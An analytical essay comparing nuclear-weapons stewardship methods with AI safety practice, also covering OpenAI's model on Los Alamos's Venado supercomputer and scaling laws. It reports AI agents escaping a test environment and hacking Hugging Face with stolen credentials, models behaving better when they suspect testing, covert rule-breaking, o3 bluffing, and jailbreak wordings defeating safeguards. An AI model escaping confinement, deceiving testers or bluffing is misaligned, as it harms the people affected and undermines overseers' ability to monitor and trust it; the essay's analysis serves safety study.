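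Rival laboratories help judge each other's weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*, the head of each weapons laboratory must use a red team that includes experts from the other two. The team challenges the laboratory's assessment and gives the head its findings. The NNSA may also have Los Alamos experts independently evaluate Livermore's warheads, and Livermore experts evaluate Los Alamos's. These evaluators have access to all the surveillance and underground test data, and they do their own calculations and experiments.

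In 2015 the National Academies judged peer review at the laboratories healthy overall, although Los Alamos and Livermore had little written guidance on it outside the major reviews. They also described a failure of peer review in a design contest for a new "reliable replacement warhead", where experts from the competing laboratories had no chance to criticise one another's ideas before the final designs went to the NNSA and potential users. The contest produced innovative designs and, the committee said, deep resentments.

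Finally, each laboratory director reports on the weapons their laboratory is responsible for. The commander of Strategic Command, the part of the armed forces that would have to use the weapons, reports separately. The secretaries of energy and defence send the results to the President with a joint letter and, as GAO noted, unaltered copies of the directors' reports. According to GAO, the whole process takes about 14 months, so each annual round has to begin before the previous one ends.

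The directors must also state whether any problem requires an underground test. If so, they must name the test and explain why no other method would work. This requirement is important because it obliges the people who run the stewardship program to say each year whether its methods are still good enough.

### Margin, uncertainty and the ratio between them

In 2001 the laboratories began to develop a common way of expressing their confidence, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* describes it as the NNSA's principal method for assessing the stockpile without tests. A nuclear explosion has to pass a series of "gates". For instance, the first stage of a weapon must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, M, is how far the expected performance exceeds the minimum the weapon needs. The uncertainty, U, is how wrong those two estimates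 could be, and the confidence ratio is M/U.

Suppose, to invent an example, that scientists expect a first stage to deliver 120 units of energy and the second stage needs at least 100. The estimate of delivered energy could be off by 5 units and the estimate of the minimum by 12, for unrelated reasons. Independent errors seldom all reach their worst at once, so the scientists combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

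- M = 120 − 100 = 20
- U = √(5² + 12²) = 13
- M/U = 20/13 ≈ 1.54

Now an inspection finds a kind of ageing that nobody had considered and that could shift performance by 20 units either way. The total uncertainty rises to √(5² + 12² + 20²), or about 24, and the ratio drops to 0.84. The weapon is the same as it was the day before, but the scientists have learned that they knew less about it than they thought. With a ratio below one, they have no basis for confidence that it will pass the gate.

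The result depends on the rule for combining the uncertainties. The National Research Council's illustration simply adds them, which is more cautious than the square-root rule. With plain addition, the original ratio in the example is 20/17, or 1.18. If the new uncertainty were 10 units instead of 20, the ratio would be 1.22 under the square-root rule and 0.74 under plain addition, so the weapon would pass only under the square-root rule.

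The committee also found that the laboratories had no agreed definition of what an uncertainty of 13 meant. It could be one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, or two. If the errors follow a bell curve and the margin is 20, the chance that the weapon falls short is about 1 in 16 if 13 is one standard deviation, but about 1 in 1,000 if it is two. For this and other reasons, the laboratories wanted the ratio of margin to uncertainty to be well above one before they found it reassuring.

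Another of the committee's examples illustrates two meanings of a 90 per cent chance of success. In the first case, loose manufacturing causes one device in ten to fail, so using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99 per cent. In the second, the devices are practically identical and scientists are 90 per cent sure of the physics that decides whether they all work, so the chance stays at 90 per cent however many are used. Copies of an AI model mostly resemble the second case. They share the same internal numbers, so a trick that defeats one copy's safeguards will usually defeat those of millions.

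Overall, the committee called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and urged the laboratories to use it more. The committee described some of QMU's practical results in the National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*. The W88 warhead has a high yield for its weight, which left its first stage with little margin from the start. QMU analysis led Los Alamos to close a nine-year investigation and make two design changes that the laboratory expected to add margin.

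Its criticisms were substantial, though. In the 2007 assessment, the laboratories applied QMU explicitly to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed mattered most. A Sandia representative described that laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized", and a senior manager there said measuring uncertainty was still a goal. The list of gates was also incomplete, which seems to me the most serious kind of fault, because a ratio of 5 at every listed gate is no help if the weapon fails at an unlisted one. Better calculations cannot by themselves reveal a missing gate. These findings are about 18 years old, and practice has presumably improved since then.

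### A forecast that met its test

Most conclusions about warheads are never decisively tested, because nobody detonates the weapons. Fusion research at Livermore is a partial exception. The laboratory's National Ignition Facility points 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder a few millimetres wide, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of heavy hydrogen until its atoms fuse. On 5 December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, more than the 2.05 megajoules the lasers had delivered. This was the first time anyone had achieved ignition in that sense. A few days earlier, a group at Livermore had given the laboratory's leaders a probability of ignition.

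According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, the figure was 50.2 per cent. The same model gave 17.3 per cent for the previous record design, from August 2021, which had produced 1.35 megajoules. The method had four main steps:

1. The group trained a neural network to imitate a physics simulation. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction*, put the training set at about 30,000 simulations. The statistics in the next step needed about a million runs, too many for the simulation itself.
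2. They worked backwards from the measurements of past shots to the flaws that could have produced them, such as a lopsided implosion or capsule material mixing into the fuel.
3. The laboratory had fired the August 2021 design again several times, with different results. From these repeats the group estimated how much the flaws vary from shot to shot.
4. They ran a small set of new simulations of the December design and used them to adjust the neural network. Kruse, Kur and colleagues, in *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*, explain how the group chose which simulations to run. The adjusted network then showed how the new design would perform if it suffered the same range of flaws.

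Published accounts disagree about the probability. Kustowski and colleagues gave 48 per cent for the December shot and 7 per cent for the older design. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) says the prediction made before the experiment was over 70 per cent. The likely explanation, given in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, is that later changes to the model's physics raised its estimate from 50 to 70 per cent. If so, the laboratory's leaders saw the lower number, which is the right one for judging the forecast because scientists calculated it before they knew the result.

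The shot's success is also weak evidence for the model, because a forecast of 50 per cent would have fitted a failure equally well. The predicted range of energies is better evidence. The group expected two to three times the energy of the 2021 record, or roughly 2.7 to 4 megajoules, and the measured 3.15 megajoules fell inside that range. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same laser energy also supported the model. Kelli Humbird, one of its developers, cautioned that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model."

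The emphasis on variation between shots was sensible, because a single predicted yield would have hidden most of it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) reports that the facility set a record of 8.6 megajoules in April 2025 by retesting a design that had previously yielded 5 megajoules. The laboratory credited a better target and better delivery of the laser energy.

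The forecast supports only the conclusion that simulation, past measurements and honest statistics can together predict a new case close to ones scientists have already tested. The fusion group had repeat shots from the year before and could check its predictions again within months. Weapons designers have neither advantage with a complete warhead, so the ignition result is weaker evidence for their forecasts.

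### How AI developers argue that a model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear-power and aviation engineers have long written them, and AI researchers have begun to adapt the idea. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out sensitive data. A red team builds models that attempt the theft in a mock-up of the company's systems, and the developers measure how often the safeguards stop them.

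The argument depends on three claims: that the red team brought out the model's full ability, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the mock-up, and that the developers estimated the real risk conservatively from the test results. A weapons scientist would recognise the second as a validation problem and the third as a margin problem.

Capability thresholds allow a simpler argument. If a model cannot do much to help someone make a pathogen, it needs few safeguards against that use. Once it passes the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's "High" level works this way, and Anthropic has its own thresholds.

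| Step in stewardship | Nearest step at an AI company | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of ageing parts | Monitoring of a released model and its users | The model doesn't wear out, but its users, its tools and the attacks on it change |
| Small experiments | Capability tests and red-teaming | Testers can run the whole model as often as they can afford |
| Simulation | Mock-ups of real use, and forecasts from earlier models | No established equations connect the mock-up to the world |
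| Verification and validation | Checking that tests run correctly, draw out full ability and predict real harm | There are few real catastrophes to compare with, fortunately |
| Review by a rival laboratory | Review by outside evaluators | The company usually decides what they may see and publish |
| Directors' yearly assessment | A decision to release, often with a published safety report | The company judges its own product, under commercial pressure |

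The freedom to run the whole model is a real advantage for AI developers. Weapons scientists gave up their nearest equivalent in 1992.

In principle, a developer could calculate a confidence ratio for a threshold. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on a set of laboratory-planning tasks, and a new model scores 60, leaving a margin of 20. Better prompting might change the score by 10 points, and the experts might have misplaced the threshold by 15. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is about 18 and the ratio is 1.1. If someone then builds software that lets the model search the literature and check its own work, the uncertainty about its score might grow to 20 points. The combined uncertainty would rise to 25, and the ratio would fall to 0.8.

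I invented these numbers too, and real ones would be hard to get. The 80 comes from expert opinion, which nothing like an underground test has checked. The error in the score is also lopsided, because testers are much more likely to miss an ability a model has than to find one it lacks. Even so, the exercise would make a company write down how wrong its tests might be, which OpenAI's requirement to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk does not do.

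### Where the comparison is weakest

Weapons are easier to certify than AI models partly because their physics is better understood, though the four knobs show that this understanding is incomplete. A weapons scientist who turns a knob is filling a gap in a theory that otherwise works, and can say roughly where the gap is. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a model will do from the numbers inside it. Their scaling laws predict a model's average error, but not whether it will deceive its users.

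AI models also change much faster than weapon designs. The stockpile contains a handful of weapon types, most of them decades old, so 14 months is a reasonable time to spend assessing them. AI companies release new models every few months, and a company that spent 14 months assessing one might well finish after withdrawing it from sale.

This makes the earlier tests less useful. The National Research Council thought the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a test explosion if its design were close enough to ones they had already tested, and asked them to find ways to quantify "closeness". AI developers have a harder version of this problem. They have far more than a thousand past tests, but nearly all were of models they have since replaced, and there is no accepted measure of how close a new model is to an old one. A change in training that barely affects most scores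 might greatly affect one dangerous ability.

Unlike plutonium, models may also behave differently because someone is testing them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

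The confidence ratio cannot easily account for such an error. In the weapons example, an unknown could raise or lower performance. If a model behaves better whenever it notices a test, however, every result makes it look safer than it is, and repeating the same tests only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Testers would have to disguise the tests, study what happens inside the model, or gather evidence from real use.

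People who want to misuse an AI model actively search for inputs that its developers missed, whereas a warhead's hidden flaw is triggered only by chance. An average failure rate is therefore less informative for AI than for warheads. A safeguard that fails once in 100,000 random attempts may fail every time for someone who has found the right wording, and that person can share that wording with others.

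### Independent review and the freedom to disagree

These methods are of little use if the people who run them cannot report bad news. The U.S. Code gives the directors of the weapons laboratories unusual protection. Nobody, including a representative of the President, may take action against a director for giving the President, the National Security Council or Congress a professional view on the safety or reliability of the weapons.

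The laboratories' independence has limits. The National Research Council concluded that outside bodies could review the laboratories' approach but could not redo the analysis. Most of the necessary expertise belongs to people from the weapons programme. All three laboratories also depend on NNSA funding, so none is a disinterested critic of the programme as a whole.

The legal protection covers directors and a few senior officials, not ordinary staff. James Doyle, a political scientist who had worked at Los Alamos for 17 years, published an article in 2013 that called for abolishing nuclear weapons. He had written it in his own time, and the laboratory's reviewers had cleared it. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014) reports that the chief classification officer then declared the article classified, overruling three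 trained colleagues who had found nothing secret in it. The laboratory suspended Doyle's clearance for a month and ended his employment in July 2014.

Doyle said managers had told him he was part of a round of layoffs, but he believed the real reason was retaliation for the article. An internal review found that he had followed the rules, but also that the officials had acted in good faith and had not infringed his intellectual freedom. The Energy Department upheld the classification and dismissed his whistleblower claim. Because he was arguing about nuclear policy, the case is little evidence of whether the laboratories tolerate bad news about a warhead. It does show how quickly outsiders can become unable to tell a dispute over secrecy from one over opinion.

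OpenAI faced a similar dispute in October 2026 over its dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had worked on the safety-case sketch described above, and Balesni on the study of covert behaviour. The background to the dispute was an accident OpenAI revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents got out of their test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

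Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he understood the company to be implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to the three researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

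OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement quoted in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

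According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages with that researcher to disappear. The three said they had raised concerns inside the company about new designs that might make models more capable but harder to understand.

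The public evidence does not show who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them routinely. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its findings, since they might reveal the secrets it wanted to protect. But the researchers say it never gave even them a written explanation, and without one they can hardly rebut the charge. Doyle lost his case, but he at least had a written internal review and a formal appeal.

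The dismissals matter for the safety argument in a way that Doyle's did not, because a company that wants to show it can monitor its models needs outsiders to check the claim, and they need to talk to the staff who know where the monitoring fails. If those staff fear for their jobs, the outsiders may hear only what the company has approved. After the dismissals, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", but it too excluded information about its models' designs.

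OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to guard their designs, because a leaked one could be worth a great deal to a competitor. The weapons laboratories also have secrets, but the government can let Los Alamos experts examine Livermore's warheads because it owns both laboratories' secrets and clears the people who see them. The two companies own their secrets separately and compete for the same customers. A comparable review would need inspectors whom both companies trusted with their designs and neither could dismiss.

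## Supercomputing: OpenAI's models on Los Alamos's Venado machine

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for all three weapons laboratories to use. The company also said that some of its researchers with security clearances would help oversee the work. The arrangement brought a commercial AI model near some of the most closely guarded data in the United States. It is also a test of how much of supercomputing specialists' knowledge is relevant to safety.

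### How the model reached a classified network

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the partnership on 30 January. OpenAI would supply one of its o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and the laboratory would move Venado to a classified network where Livermore and Sandia could share it. The machine was less than a year old. It has 2,560 "superchips", each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU, and another 920 chips that have only ordinary processors.

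The model itself arrived in May, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating reported from Los Alamos in January 2026 and published that April. OpenAI staff came with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied the weights could have run the model without OpenAI's permission.

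Accounts differ slightly on the date of the network move. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), first published on 8 May, described the move as under way. NNSA (2025) announced on 28 August that OpenAI's models were running on Venado after a move "earlier this year", while Vox dates the move to August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. Planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and checking safeguards against biological threats.

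Staff at the three laboratories type questions at their desks, much as the public does with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

Running a finished model on secret data is different from training one on it. Vox describes the records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests as training data for AI, but none of the announcements say that OpenAI received any of these records or trained o3 on them. In a 2026 brochure, Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed to build its own advanced models from experimental records, including those of weapons tests. Such a model would contain weapons secrets, so its weights would need as much protection as the records.

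The partnership was still in place in the second half of 2026, although little about it is public. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published in July, lists Venado among the company's existing work with the laboratories but does not name the model running there. OpenAI has released much stronger models since o3, but someone has to physically bring in a new model to install it on a machine on an isolated network.

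Most of OpenAI's newer commitments concern the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The company promised $4 million of access to its coding agent for about 2,000 researchers. It will also support two large research campaigns. One is a search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which Pruet and colleagues thought might make submarines easier to find. OpenAI lists national security among the possible benefits but does not mention submarines.

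NNSA (2026) also announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon, for secret data that includes nuclear-weapons information. Bennet (2026) reported in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* that two new Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision, should be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. Scientists outside the weapons programme are particularly interested in Vision, the less secret of the two, because Venado's move to the classified network cut off several of their projects.

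### The review by cleared researchers

OpenAI described its oversight of the nuclear work in one sentence of *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). It promised a "careful and selective review" of how the laboratories would use the model, along with safety advice from company researchers with security clearances. The sentence leaves unclear whether those researchers would also conduct the review or only advise. OpenAI did not say what the review criteria were or whether a reviewer could refuse a use.

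The scope is also uncertain. OpenAI wrote of reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. Mike Lang, who now directs the National Security AI Office that Pruet set up, gave Vox a wider list of what AI might do with the laboratory's secret data. It could help to invent an explosive that does not go off when dropped, or make weapon components cheaper and easier to manufacture. The safer explosive fits OpenAI's description well, but improvements in manufacturing could equally help to build more weapons.

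Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, went further in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in War on the Rocks. He wrote that the Genesis Mission would improve warhead designs and speed up production, and he called for new weapons beyond those already planned. He would leave decisions about using the weapons to the President and said that AI should never replace accountable people. Neither Williams nor Lang was describing o3's actual tasks. But if the laboratories want AI for such work, a reviewer at OpenAI will eventually have to decide whether designing a new warhead counts as reducing the risk of nuclear war.

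There seems to be no public account of how the review has worked in practice. OpenAI's July 2026 post does not mention the review, and neither does its *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), which leaves the governance of future projects to later agreements. The laboratory and the NNSA left it out of their announcements too. The review may be working well in secret, but OpenAI could publish how many uses it had examined, changed and refused without revealing anything about weapons.

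The review matters more on Venado than it would on OpenAI's ordinary service, where the company's investigators can search conversations for signs of abuse. On Venado's isolated network they see only what the laboratory shows them, so a review before the work starts has to catch much of what monitoring would catch elsewhere. Reviewing is one of the few jobs that plainly require both access and skill, since the reviewer needs a clearance and would also need to understand how o3 fails.

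One such failure came up on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, after van der Weij posted extracts from the Vox article there. A reader replied that they were worried about o3's tendency to bluff rather than about it taking control, and hoped that the laboratory used it only for tasks with checkable answers. A reviewer could require this. The laboratory might then accept o3's suggestion for an experiment on ageing plutonium, but not its estimate of a pit's lifetime.

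Los Alamos also has its own controls. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million classified documents. It answers questions with results from the documents themselves, so users can check the source. Its developers also had to ensure that users could open only files for which they had both the clearance and a need to know. AI makes this old rule harder to apply because a model that can read every file might combine two facts that the laboratory deliberately kept separate so that no one person would know both.

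### What the specialists know

The operators of a machine like Venado have to divide its time among users. A job that needs 2,000 chips at once must wait until 2,000 are free, and meanwhile the scheduling software runs shorter jobs on the idle chips. Operators measure this time in node-hours, where a node is one of the many computers that make up the machine. The new Lux supercomputer at Oak Ridge, a civilian national laboratory, has more than 500 nodes and provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Five hundred nodes running nonstop would provide about 4.4 million, and maintenance and repairs presumably account for part of the difference.

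#### Running through failures

Large machines break often because they have so many parts. A calculation that uses thousands of chips together usually stops when one of them fails, so programmers periodically save its state, called a checkpoint, and restart from the last one. The best interval between checkpoints balances the time spent saving against the work lost at each failure.

John Young published a simple rule for the best interval in 1974. Call the time to save *s*, the interval *t* and the mean time between failures *m*. Saving takes up a share *s/t* of the machine's time. Each failure destroys, on average, half an interval's work, which costs a share *t/2m*. The total is smallest when these two costs are equal, which gives:

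interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)

If saving takes 5 minutes and failures come every 180 minutes, the interval is √1,800, or about 42 minutes. The machine then loses about 12 per cent of its time to saving and another 12 per cent to repeated work.

| Case | Time to save | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5 min | 180 min | 42 min | 24% |
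| Ten times faster saving | 0.5 min | 180 min | 13 min | 7% |
| Ten times as many parts | 5 min | 18 min | 13 min | 75% |
| Both changes | 0.5 min | 18 min | 4 min | 24% |

The rule is only approximate when failures come as often as in the third case, but it is clear enough that nobody could run such a machine profitably. A company that builds a computer ten times larger has to save its data ten times faster, or buy more reliable parts, to stay as efficient.

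The figure of 180 minutes is realistic. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected stoppages in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Hardware problems caused roughly 78 per cent of them. Individual GPUs were quite reliable, averaging one stoppage in nearly six years of running time. At that rate, a calculation using all 2,560 of Venado's GPUs would stop about every 20 hours.

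Meta nevertheless spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. By Young's rule, that requires saving each checkpoint in less than a minute, even before counting restart time. Those numbers are more than two years old, and companies have since built much larger clusters, but developers seldom publish such detailed failure records.

#### Isolation and repeatability

Engineers on an isolated network cannot download missing software or ask the supplier to log in and fix a fault. They have to inspect what comes in, control what goes out and keep records of both. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that isolated weapons networks are still open to some attacks, and that thieves may prefer the less protected systems around them, such as those used to prepare data.

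Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, each 4 disappears in rounding and the answer is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thousands of processors working on a calculation may finish in a different order each time, so the last digits can change between runs. In a language model, a tiny difference can occasionally change one word, and everything the model writes after that word may then differ.

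Weapons simulations need high precision to keep such errors small, whereas AI models work well with much coarser arithmetic, so some of what a laboratory specialist knows about numerical accuracy is of little use to an AI company. The two fields' computing needs are also diverging. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reported in May 2026 that Sandia was testing chips from a small Israeli company because the big manufacturers increasingly design theirs for AI.

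### Which of these skills serve safety

Secure deployment has the strongest claim to being safety work, because it protects weights from theft and can also confine a model that tries to act outside its task. The accident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face was a failure of confinement, and people who run classified networks have spent their careers on closely related problems. However, they usually defend against outsiders and disloyal employees, and have less experience with a capable agent that looks for a way out from inside the network.

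Recording what every node is doing also helps an operator notice when somebody is training a model without permission, or when a model is using more of the machine than its task requires. Governments would need similar records to calculate the National Inference Compute that Pruet and colleagues proposed. The records show how much computing somebody used, but usually not what it was for.

Repeatable tests let safety researchers tell whether a model has improved or only gave better answers by chance. Venado helps with this because the laboratory holds a fixed copy of the model that OpenAI cannot quietly update, but the results therefore describe an old model.

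Scheduling and recovery from failures mainly make training faster and cheaper, for dangerous models as much as for safe ones. ExecutiveGov's *LANL Transitions Most Production Computing to OpenCHAMI* describes a typical achievement. Los Alamos moved more than 11,000 nodes to new management software and cut the downtime for upgrades, which is valuable but has no particular connection to safety. Researchers can also go back through checkpoints, the versions of a model saved for recovery, to find when an unwanted behaviour first appeared.

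Pruet is the clearest example of someone who went from laboratory computing to an AI company, but he turned to international security and took up none of this work. Rob Leland, by contrast, joined Sandia in 1990 as a supercomputing researcher and became its first chief AI officer in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sandia Names Rob Leland Chief AI Officer*. His main priorities are faster engineering, more productive support staff and better AI tools for employees, although he also wants Sandia to lead on secure use.

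The examples of two senior managers reveal little about the engineers below them. An AI company that hired a specialist in checkpoints would probably assign that person to its training clusters, and would have no reason to announce the hire as a contribution to safety.

### What the laboratory's staff think about AI risk

Keating found the people at Los Alamos remarkably calm about the possibility that AI might destroy humanity. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, dismissed the idea that the laboratory was building Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, had no estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and doubted that most colleagues had one. "I don't think I've ever had that conversation," he said. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called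 the technology "just more math".

Some staff compared people who fear AI with the wartime scientists who feared that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos took that fear seriously and calculated that the air would lose energy much faster than any reaction could supply it. The comparison is less reassuring than the staff may have intended, because nobody has a similar calculation for AI.

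These interviews are weak evidence about a laboratory with around 18,000 employees. Keating quoted only a few of them, most in senior posts, and people who work with secrets may choose their words carefully with a reporter. Also, a person with no estimate of a risk does not necessarily think it is small. Van der Weij wanted more people to know what Keating had found but admitted not knowing what to conclude from it.

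The interviews suggest that a career at Los Alamos does not by itself explain Pruet's worries about AI. If it did, such worries should be common among those who stayed, but Keating hardly encountered them. Working at OpenAI cannot be the source of his worries either, because he was already voicing them in March 2025, while he still directed the office where Fairchild became deputy director.

Self-selection is a more likely explanation. Suppose one employee in twenty is seriously worried about AI, and the worried ones are fifty times as likely as the others to move to a safety job. They would then make up nearly three quarters of those who moved, and an outsider who met only the leavers would greatly overestimate how common such worry is at the laboratory. The numbers are invented, but the effect requires only that worried employees be much more willing than others to leave.

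Pruet's background may still have shaped some of his views. Lang told Keating that it was a mistake to treat AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race, a phrase that also makes Pruet uncomfortable. Lang preferred to remember the Manhattan Project as many kinds of scientist working towards one goal, which Van der Weij found odd because the project began as a race against Germany. The laboratory's brochure describes a "pivotal race to gain advantage", so Pruet and Lang may share a view that is common among the laboratory's scientists but differs from its official position.

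Some of the people who stayed at Los Alamos are concerned too. Generous and Cook, Pruet's co-authors on the Los Alamos paper, had joined him in warning about AI outside human control only a few months before Keating's visit. A company that wants people with such concerns can find them at Los Alamos, but it would have to ask candidates what they think, because having worked there is a poor guide to their views.

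## Physicists, scaling laws and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Unlike Pruet, who joined an existing AI company, two theoretical physicists helped found one, Anthropic. A measurement they had led at OpenAI in 2020 influenced Anthropic's policy for deciding whether a model was safe to train. Both the measurement and the policy are public, so outsiders can trace this influence more closely than anything in Pruet's career. However, the physicists measured a model's average error, while a safety policy has to deal with particular abilities.

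### The physicists

According to the list of contributions in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, several engineers built the software and datasets, and Dario Amodei "provided guidance". Kaplan was then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University and a consultant for OpenAI. He earned his doctorate at Harvard in 2009 and did research at SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). A copy of his Wikipedia entry, *Jared Kaplan*, gives his thesis title as "Aspects of holography". In physics, holography is the idea that a theory with gravity can be equivalent to one without gravity in fewer dimensions. McCandlish finished a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford in 2017 and then worked at Boston University.

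Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, is harder to classify. He has a physics degree from Stanford, but his doctoral work at Princeton was on the electrical activity of nerve cells, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he says he started his career as a biologist. Anthropic's other founders include Jack Clark, a former journalist, and Tom Brown, one of the engineers on the scaling paper. Two of the founders are therefore physicists, or three on a generous count.

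### What they measured

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Researchers score it by its loss, the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan and McCandlish's group trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. To isolate the effect of size, they gave each model enough data and training that neither limited its performance. They also compared models that had the same number of parameters but different shapes, some deep and narrow and others shallow and wide. Shape had so little effect that they could ignore it. A model with 6 very wide layers, for example, came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers.

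They also had to decide what to count. When they included the parameters that convert each token into numbers, called embeddings, models of different depths followed different curves. When they left the embeddings out, the curves merged into one. Physicists often look for a variable that does this, because it suggests that they have found the quantity that controls the result. The merged curve was a straight line on logarithmic axes, which means a power law:

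L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a fall of 16 per cent.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 6% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

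The last two rows go beyond the largest model in the experiment. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters by this formula. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing, with an exponent of 0.050. They saw no sign of the trends bending but expected them to flatten eventually.

The method resembles physics but did not require physicists. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, most of them computer scientists and engineers, published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which reported power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The 2020 paper added a much wider range of sizes, an equation that combined model size and data, and a rule for allocating a computing budget, which was its most influential result but turned out to be wrong.

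### The correction

Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best model size grows as computing to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data only as computing to the power 0.27. A company with 100 times as much computing should therefore make its model about 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, which followed a few months later, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens.

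In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and reached a different rule, that a company with 100 times more computing should make both the model and the dataset about ten times larger. To test this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, using about as much computing as DeepMind had used for an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, and it did better on most tests.

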